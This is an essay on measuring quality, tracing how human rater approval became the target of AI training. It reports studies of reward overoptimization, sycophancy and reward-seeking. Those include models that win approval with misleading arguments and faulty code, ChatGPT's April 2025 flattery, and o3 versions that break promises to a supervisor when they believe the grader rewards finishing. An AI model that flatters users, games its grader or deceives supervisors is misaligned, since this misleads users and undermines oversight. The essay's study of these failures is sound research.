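Instruments that don't rely on opinions can have the same problem. In a study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as the correlation between repeated measurements of the same drive. Hunger measured in the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box, where an animal must cross an obstacle. Much of each wheel score apparently reflected how the rat behaved in wheels rather than how hungry or thirsty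 it was.

Ratings sometimes did better. When clinical psychologists were rated by staff, by teammates and by themselves, 13 of 22 traits showed clear agreement beyond what the traits had in common. Staff and teammates agreed especially well about who was talkative, with a correlation of 0.82, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own. The correlation between teammates' ratings and self-ratings, which were more independent, was only 0.43.

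### Two panels that share a weakness

An invented example shows how much agreement a shared bias can produce. Two panels of raters score a large set of AI answers for accuracy and then for clarity. Polished writing sways both panels, whichever quality they are supposed to be judging. Each panel's accuracy score is

score = 0.3 × accuracy + 0.8 × polish + noise

The clarity scores follow the same formula, with clarity in place of accuracy. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that accuracy, clarity and polish are unrelated, that they and the scores all have a standard deviation of 1, and that each score has its own random noise. To find the correlation between two scores, we multiply their weights on each ingredient they share and add the results. For the two panels' accuracy scores this gives

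0.3 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.73

Someone also checks the answers against reference books. These checks have a weight of 0.9 on accuracy and none on polish, so their correlation with either panel's accuracy scores is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: first panel and second panel | 0.73 |
| Accuracy and clarity: same panel | 0.64 |
| Accuracy: either panel and reference books | 0.27 |

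Polish supplies 0.64 of the 0.73 in the first row, so a developer who saw only that row would wrongly think the panels were good judges of accuracy. The second row shows the problem, because scores for two unrelated qualities should not agree so well. The panels still pass Campbell and Fiske's comparisons when compared only with each other, since 0.73 is higher than 0.64. They fail clearly only when compared with the reference books. The table therefore needs a method without the same bias, and neither a second panel of similar people nor a reward model trained on the first panel's scores provides one.

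Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. They called their approach "multiple operationalism" and contrasted it with Bridgman's rule that two procedures define two concepts. They wanted researchers to begin with one concept, measure it in at least two ways, and look for what the measurements have in common. Green doubts that this rescues operationalism. His doubt is reasonable, because the approach treats the quality as something beyond any one procedure.

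Psychologists have applied the repair unevenly. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test the network with numbers, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to modernise Campbell and Fiske's method, reports that statistical versions of their table often fail to reach a solution and that researchers disagree about which version to use. *We urgently need a culture of multi-operationalization in psychological research* (2024) warns that many scientific results may come from the particular way researchers measured a concept.

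### Bread, cheese and the last apple

Economists could not observe utility, the satisfaction people get from what they buy. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand that relied only on purchases. Under this approach, later called revealed preference theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Samuelson's early work as leaning strongly toward operationalism.

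In revealed preference theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. The theory has one basic rule, that she must not also reveal the opposite preference. Suppose bread costs £1 a loaf and cheese £2 a piece, and she buys four loaves and three pieces of cheese for £10. She could have bought six loaves and one piece of cheese for £8, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket. Later, bread costs £2 and cheese £1, and she buys the six loaves and one piece of cheese for £13. The first basket would have cost only £11, so she has broken the rule. An economist can discover this from her receipts, without asking her what she likes.

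For predicting what people will buy, this definition may be as harmless as Brinell hardness. It causes trouble when economists assume that people are better off with whatever they chose. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticized this assumption in *Rational Fools* (1977) with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. The first boy's complaint suggests that he would have been better off with the large apple, even though he would not have chosen it.

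If choices define preferences, the second boy is right. But the first boy may have wanted the large apple and felt that good manners required him to leave it. Sen used the term "commitment" for acting on such a duty, and argued that it can lead people to choose something other than what would make them better off.

Sen later showed that manners can also make sensible choices look inconsistent. A dinner guest who would leave the last apple in a bowl might take one if there were two. Judged by her choices alone, she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. An economist could remove the conflict by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple", but the reason for doing so comes from knowing about manners, which her choices alone don't show. With enough freedom to redescribe the options, an economist could make any choices look consistent.

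Mistakes and false beliefs cause the same problem. A man with a nut allergy who orders soup without knowing that it contains nuts does not want an allergic reaction. His order depends on both what he wants and what he believes about the soup, so we can't infer either one from the order without knowing the other. Wen's rater, who had a financial reason to be right, likewise accepted fabricated statistics because of a false belief, not a preference for false answers.

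### Respectful definitions and unequal steps

The philosopher Elina Vessonen (2021) thinks psychologists should sometimes define a quality by a test, as long as they respect what people already mean by the word. She calls this position "respectful operationalism". A questionnaire about arithmetic could not define well-being, however consistent its results were, because people don't use "well-being" to mean skill at arithmetic.

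Vessonen starts from how hard it is to show that a test measures anything beyond itself. In 2017 the psychologist Andrew Maul wrote questionnaires about properties that do not exist, and they passed many of the usual checks of validity. A researcher who can't do better than those checks might more honestly claim only what the test supports. For example, she could define "well-being" as the score on a named questionnaire and report that it rises with income. Vessonen regards this as caution. The researcher can still believe that something beyond the test explains the scores, and can replace the definition once she knows what that is.

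Two widely used depression scales show the advantages and the danger of defining a quality by a test. The Hamilton scale gives more weight to bodily symptoms than the Montgomery–Åsberg scale does, so the two define depression differently. Researchers have worked out which score on one corresponds to the other's usual threshold for recovery, which lets users compare results. But if a drug mainly helps people sleep, a scale that counts poor sleep may show an improvement even if their mood has not changed. A report that names the scale is accurate, but patients who read that the drug treats depression will expect more than better sleep.

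On Vessonen's view, a company could define "preferred answer" as the one a particular panel picks within three minutes. Calling this a "good answer" would be harder to defend, because most people expect a good answer to be free of serious factual mistakes. Gillies and Russell's objection that such a definition is automatically valid would still apply.

*The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* makes the more basic criticism that psychologists have mostly failed to address the coordination problem, which data alone cannot solve.

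The difficulty affects even a simple average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement notes that when people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, nothing guarantees that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Stevens himself distinguished scales that give only an order from scales with equal steps in 1946. Suppose two people in one group rate their happiness 4 and 4, and two in another rate theirs 2 and 5. The first group has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But if the step from 4 to 5 is three times as large as the others, the 5 should count as 7, and the second group has the higher average, 4.5 against 4, even though the answers and their order are the same.

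Some conclusions hold however unequal the steps between ratings are. For example, if everyone in one group gives a higher rating than everyone in another, the first group's ratings remain higher. Physicists could conclude more from their measurements because they had laws about temperature, but psychologists have few such laws. A rater who picks one of two answers gives only an order, which avoids the problem of unequal steps. The problem returns when a reward model turns many such choices into a number for each answer.

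## Rater approval becomes the target of AI training, 2014 to 2022

To train an AI system by reinforcement learning, developers need a score for each thing the system does. Video games come with a score, but nobody has a formula for how well a robot scrambled an egg or how helpful an answer is. Between 2014 and 2022, researchers came to use people's approval as the score. They first imagined an overseer who would think for hours about every decision, and by 2022 they were using paid raters who chose between answers on a screen.

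### An overseer who never gives a rating

In *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay on Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an AI agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano offered this as an alternative to building an AI system that pursues a goal. A powerful system with a slightly wrong goal might never correct the mistake, and might hide it. An approval-directed agent would accept a correction whenever Hugh approved of one. Christiano also expected errors in the setup to do less harm. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions carelessly, the agent would behave carelessly, and people would soon notice. Hugh would also have to evaluate only the agent's next action, not the entire future of the universe.

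The drawback is that Hugh's judgment limits the agent. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. The words "at length" matter because more thought can improve his judgment. Hugh never actually rates anything, so Christiano could imagine him with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight, even if the agent makes billions of small decisions a second. In one version, the agent predicts what Hugh would say after a few hours of thought, which Christiano preferred to a very long time because someone who reflected for long enough might stop caring about the real world or decide that it was a simulation.

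This definition resembles Thomson's definition of temperature, which relies on an ideal engine that nobody could build. Nobody carries out Christiano's procedure either, so it isn't an operational definition in Bridgman's original sense. Both definitions allow a real reading to be wrong. Hugh's hasty click, for example, may differ from what he would say after hours of thought. Joule and Thomson could calculate how far real air departs from an ideal gas, but Christiano had no similar way to calculate how far a quick rating departs from a considered one.

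The Arbital essay also shows that Hugh has to decide what his ratings mean. Suppose a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and the agent believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If he instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to staying off, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the agent stays off. Hugh ranks the actions in the same order under both schemes, but only the second takes into account how bad a collapse would be.

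### Three to five seconds per choice

Christiano was less comfortable with a version in which the agent learns from examples what Hugh approves of, and he would not have used it where the stakes were high. Christiano, Leike and colleagues later built something close to it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to score the agent's behavior, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the agent did.

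Most of these tasks already had a score, which the researchers hid from the agent. They could therefore check whether approval led to the right behavior. In all the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real score. Human choices were usually only slightly less useful than choices computed from the score.

The hidden score also exposed failures. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made early in training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

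They also taught agents some behaviors that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it. Watching seems good enough for a backflip, because anyone can see whether the robot lands upright, but people can't check a long medical answer just by looking at it.

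### Turning choices into scores

The simplest revealed preference theory requires a shopper's choices to be consistent, but raters often disagree with each other and with themselves. Christiano and his co-authors therefore used a formula that predicts how often people will choose each option. If a reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

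P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability that people prefer output A to output B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952. If people prefer A 75 percent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the difference in scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

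Elo ratings in chess work the same way with a smaller unit. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used them to compare AI systems, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

| People prefer A | Difference in reward | Difference in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 |
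| 99% | 4.60 | 798 |

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of its predictions. The zero is therefore arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, where it was set at the melting point of ice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the zero so that answers written by their own raters scored 0 on average.

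The steps on this scale are equal in one respect, because a difference of 1.10 always means odds of 3 to 1. Researchers can test this. If people prefer A to B 75 percent of the time, and B to C 75 percent of the time, the differences add up to 2.20, so they should prefer A to C 90 percent of the time. If they preferred A only 70 percent of the time, no set of scores could fit all three results. Like Regnault's comparability test, this test can show that a scale fails even if nobody knows the true values.

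But a large difference in score means that people consistently choose one answer, not necessarily that it is much better. If two answers differ only by one spelling mistake, nearly everyone who notices it will pick the answer without it, so the scores will be far apart even though the answers are almost equally good. A dangerous medical error that few raters notice will barely change the score. Hugh had the same problem at the bridge when he recorded only which action was best.

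The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues allows for careless raters by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random answers will favor A, so a 75 percent preference for A means that people favor A about 78 percent of the time when they are paying attention (0.9 × 0.78 + 0.05 ≈ 0.75). The difference in reward then rises from 1.10 to about 1.25. This corrects for slips that are equally likely to favor either answer, but if most raters make the same mistake, the formula treats it as a preference.

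Bai and colleagues compared their reward model's predictions with people's choices and found that its probabilities were very accurate when it was trained only on judgments of helpfulness. This is good evidence that the scores measure approval, but it doesn't show whether approval is a good measure of helpfulness.

### Summaries that the researchers liked

Two OpenAI projects applied the method to writing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) described its tasks as ones where human judgment defines the reward. The researchers used 60,000 comparisons to train a system to summarize text. It copied whole sentences from the original, and raters thought it did very well, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb.

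In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted that the earlier raters had approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. They therefore supervised their own raters much more closely, giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a chat room and tracking how often they agreed with the researchers. Raters agreed with researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent.

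The paper defines the task as producing short summaries that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments". A rater's disagreement with the researchers could therefore count as an error, but the researchers had no further standard for their own choices. They did say they judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the original post to someone who can read only the summary.

Until then, developers had often scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a summary written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues called it a rough proxy for quality. ROUGE scores matched raters' judgments about 57 percent of the time for summaries from systems trained to imitate human-written ones, and about 50 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance, for summaries from a system trained on rater approval.

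The researchers also tested their reward model against human choices. As they trained systems to score higher on it, raters at first liked the summaries more, then less, although the predicted approval kept rising. Eventually the reward model tended to give its highest scores to the summaries that people liked least. The team discovered this over-optimization by going back to human raters, whose approval served as the reference, as the hidden game score had in 2017.

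Summaries are easy to judge because a careful rater can compare them with the original posts. Stiennon and his co-authors thought it was fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. They warned that researchers' opinions should probably not be the standard for tasks where people disagree about what the system should do.

### What raters took "helpful" to mean

By 2022, companies were using the method to train assistants that would answer almost any request. Ouyang's team at OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Bai's team at Anthropic trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless. The two companies gave their raters very different amounts of guidance.

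The Anthropic researchers wrote that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They mostly let raters interpret the words "as they see fit", though they told raters that lying isn't helpful. They selected raters who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the AI, without checking their choices. When the researchers later judged some of the same pairs of responses, they agreed with the raters only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. It is hard to say who was wrong when they disagreed, because the researchers had left the meaning of the words to the raters.

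Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how closely they agreed with the researchers in a screening test. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. For the final evaluation, the researchers explained "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples. A helpful answer, for instance, answers the question the person meant to ask and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. When the definitions didn't settle a borderline case, raters were to use their own preference, by asking which answer they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them.

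These raters also had to guess what someone else wanted, because most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers and the raters couldn't see what a customer planned to do with the answer. Anthropic's raters wrote their own requests, so they knew what they had asked for.

OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first during InstructGPT's training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because this was "what we really care about". The change suggests that the researchers had an idea of good output that neither set of instructions fully captured. If the rating procedure defined good output instead, the team trained the model for one quality and tested it for another.

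Both assistants picked up habits from the details of the rating task. When Anthropic's raters tried to provoke harmful replies, they chose the more harmful of each pair. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few examples of thoughtful replies to dangerous requests. Early versions of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. OpenAI had told its raters to reward humility about what can be known. Its researchers suspected this was partly why InstructGPT, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, replied that nobody could accurately predict it.

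### Proxy, aim or definition

Rater approval was also a main test of success for both assistants. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "our main metric is labeler preference ratings", and their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues reported that raters preferred their assistant's answers to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, but urged caution because many of the questions were easy.

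Both teams also used other tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and AI systems to repeat common falsehoods. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, and Anthropic's larger models also improved on the test after training. These results support training on rater approval, since it also made the systems more truthful.

The Anthropic researchers were the most open about treating approval as a proxy. They gave the example of an answer about the origin of the word "gaol" that contained mistakes most readers would miss without a reference book. They warned that training on human feedback no longer penalizes errors properly once they become subtle enough, and they expected other methods to work better for honesty. In a footnote, they defined a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as one that was "truly, thoroughly, and fundamentally"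 so, not just one that raters scored highly.

Other designers made approval the stated aim, at least for a particular task. Christiano's team informally described the agent's goal as producing behavior that the human prefers. Stiennon's team treated ROUGE as an imperfect proxy for human judgment. Ouyang's team used the word "proxy" for predicting the next word of a text, the task on which language models are first trained. The team's stated aim was a model that follows the user's intentions, but they said that training had aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of its raters and researchers, not with human values in general.

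Training for rater approval is reasonable when raters can see everything that matters, as with a backflip or a short summary. Approval was also a clearly better target than ROUGE. Training for it is less reasonable when a rater has to guess what a customer wanted or can't tell whether an answer is true.

Rater approval can also become the definition of a quality unintentionally, when nobody checks that quality any other way. Both 2022 teams tested truthfulness separately but relied mainly on raters' preferences to measure helpfulness. Neither reported checking whether users finished the job they wanted help with. Bai's team plainly meant more by "helpful" than what its raters chose, but its tests would probably not have shown whether those raters consistently misjudged helpfulness.

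### Training since 2022

In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* described a way to train an assistant with less human judgment. Its researchers, also at Anthropic, still used people's choices to train for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they had an AI model compare answers using a short list of written principles. People had to decide what the principles should say but no longer judged each pair of answers for harm.

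Human feedback is only one of the training stages Lambert describes in 2026. A computer can check some results, so a program that fails its tests gets a low score however well it reads. But unsound advice can still get a high score if raters are the only check and it pleases them.

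## Approval and other measures come apart, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can show that raters approve of bad answers only if they can identify bad answers without asking the same raters. Between 2022 and 2026 they used answer keys, program tests, their own slower checking and surveys of how users felt afterwards. They repeatedly found that approval rose while some other quality that people mean by "good" stayed level or fell.

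### The curve of over-optimization

In 2020, Stiennon's team found that people came to like summaries less even as a reward model scored them ever more highly. Paying people to track this throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a large reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. They called its score the "gold" standard. This model made the choices that raters would normally make, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those choices. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and recorded both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

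The simplest way to optimize is to have the system write n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. For this method, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold score over the original system, and d is how far the answers have moved from the original system's, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The curve is an upside-down U that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

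For illustration, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Keeping the best of about 6 answers gives a d of 1 and a gain of 0.75. Keeping the best of about 150 gives a d of 2 and the largest possible gain, 1. Keeping the best of 22,000 gives a d of 3, but the gain falls back to 0.75. The extra searching mostly finds answers that score well because of the small model's mistakes.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d). Gao and his co-authors worked out the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. They also showed that ordinary random error in the small model could not explain the fall, because random error would make the gains smaller than the small model predicted, but the gold score would still go up.

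The experiment by Gao and colleagues is limited because its gold standard was itself a reward model trained on raters' choices. The experiment therefore measured how far an imitation of approval can diverge from the approval it imitates. If the gold model scored confident mistakes as highly as raters do, its scores would have risen as those mistakes became more common.

Later work supports the shape of the curve more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits newer methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but that a plain quadratic curve in d fits about as well. Its second measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the system's answers, so an AI model again stood in for people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)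 treats the 2022 experiment as the closest forerunner to its own work, but notes that the experiment gave no clear law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Gao's team had found only that more data helped, and that a reward model learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

### Confident mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared raters' judgments with those of more careful people. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, and another, told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked specific errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

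The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in the authoritative answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less. The researchers acknowledged that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but that alone seems unlikely to explain both results.

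Ratings of how assertive an answer seemed correlated at 0.68 with its quality scores, although different people gave the two ratings. The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound more confident. An earlier experiment in the same paper shows more directly that quality scores don't fully reflect factual accuracy. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less.

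Raters also had trouble judging one quality at a time, another instance of Thorndike's halo effect. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different question, the raters rightly called it irrelevant but also marked it as less factually accurate.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is easiest to measure on questions with known answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, put such questions to five AI assistants and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of the questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. The assistants could name the author of a famous poem when asked, but often went along with a user who credited the poem to someone else.

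To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons Anthropic had collected for its helpful assistant. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers used a statistical model to predict from these labels which answer the rater had picked. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. In a separate test, people and reward models usually preferred a correct answer to a well-written one that confirmed a user's mistake, but not always.

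Those results made rater approval the usual explanation for sycophancy, but two studies from late 2026 suggest that it only partly explains it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. The models first learned from example answers, and after that stage their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent as high as they would be after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

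Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 saved versions of models from five families and found that models which had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, while every version with later training sometimes did. Yang's team, however, found that models at the earliest stage abandoned correct answers in well over half of its tests. The two groups tested models in different ways, and it is not yet clear which result for that stage is right. Neither study supports the view that sycophancy first appears when raters start choosing between answers.

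Raters' tastes could still enter earlier, through the example answers. OpenAI, for example, says that its example answers come from people or existing models, and an existing model may have learned its habits from rater approval. But whether approval can define good output depends more on whether raters mark sycophancy down than on where it starts, and Sharma's analysis suggests that they tend to rate it higher.

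### More approval, no more right answers

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of how training a model on human approval affects the people who give it. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged output from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program. As a second measure, the researchers checked the answers against a key that three to five people had settled with no time limit, and ran the programs through an average of 34 tests per problem.

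The researchers tried two reward models for reading. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI systems. For programming they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. This crudely imitated the raters, student programmers who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own. Passing the two tests correlated with a rater's verdict at 0.59, almost as strongly as another rater's verdict did (0.63) and more strongly than correctness did (0.49).

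| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, unhurried judges | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first case, raters picked the wrong one of two answers more than half the time.

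After training, the model's output was harder to judge. Its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and made better use of selective or invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that raters thought to try. The raters put in as much effort as before, using their full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

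When Wen's team rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore mainly the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and the time limits were tight, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. But someone who looked only at the approval figures would have concluded that all three models had improved.

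### ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI made that mistake with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. It trains ChatGPT with several rewards, including ones for correctness and safety. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

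OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The button presses probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company did not report an experiment that separated the causes.

Before OpenAI launched the update, the standard test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were thinking more about tone than flattery. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users.

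The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company knew that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

OpenAI therefore had a second measure and overruled it. The testers were comparing the model with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. If OpenAI had defined good output as whatever users approve of, the testers' unease would have been irrelevant. But OpenAI says it was also watching user feedback the weekend after the launch, so a larger, slower sample of approval may have helped correct the result of a small, quick one.

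### How users rate flattery and how it affects them

Researchers have since compared what people think of a flattering AI system with how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They used only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

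In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI system. Those who used the sycophantic system were about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again, and the study's 2025 preprint reports that they rated its answers about 9 percent higher. Two further experiments used imaginary disputes and found larger effects, which did not depend on whether the replies had a warm or a mechanical tone.

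The second measure here is less objective than an answer key. Participants reported what they were willing to do, and nobody checked whether they did it. Nobody established who was at fault in the real quarrels either, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imaginary disputes partly address this problem because they came from posts where the forum had blamed the writer, although the forum also decided blame by counting votes.

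Results from a single conversation might also not hold for regular use. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI system, or to none. Those with an AI system talked to it about personal matters every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic system found the conversations more helpful and felt better understood than the others did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral system (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. When another 500 people tried all three systems without labels, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to.

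In the survey by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, people most often asked for AI to be truthful. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, suggest that people may not enjoy using an AI that puts accuracy first. They gave one model different instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly press it toward a wrong answer. The model finished with the right answer 82 percent of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60 percent with no special instructions and 9 percent when told to agree at all costs. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of these versions. The accuracy-first version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction.

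This does not show that people prefer false answers. The policy questions had no answer key, and participants may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its accuracy. They rated the most flattering version no higher than the ordinary one. In a second task, 198 people revised emails with the model's advice, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version gave the advice. Approval and benefit differed less in this task than in the studies of personal advice, perhaps because Naveed and Fain chose fairly easy emails.

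### A model that works out what the grader wants

A system trained on approval may pick up habits that raters like, and it may also learn to predict what will score well and act accordingly. A system that aims at the score in this way is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the scoring rewards the right behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at several points during a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of a version, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a programming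 task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish.

A version from late in training broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9 percent if it believed the grader wanted honesty. An early version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished, rather than honesty, therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by nearly 70 later. The late version had broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before reading any of the documents, so it was learning that the grader rewarded honesty that changed its behavior.

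A developer who tested only the copy that believed its grader was honest would have seen it keep its word 91 percent of the time and might have called it honest. Comparing it with the other copy provided the second measure.

The same pattern appeared with preferences that don't matter, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the versions sided more and more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, while their choices among those other authorities changed much less. Højmark and colleagues had first tested the method on models deliberately trained to please one authority, and it usually identified that authority.

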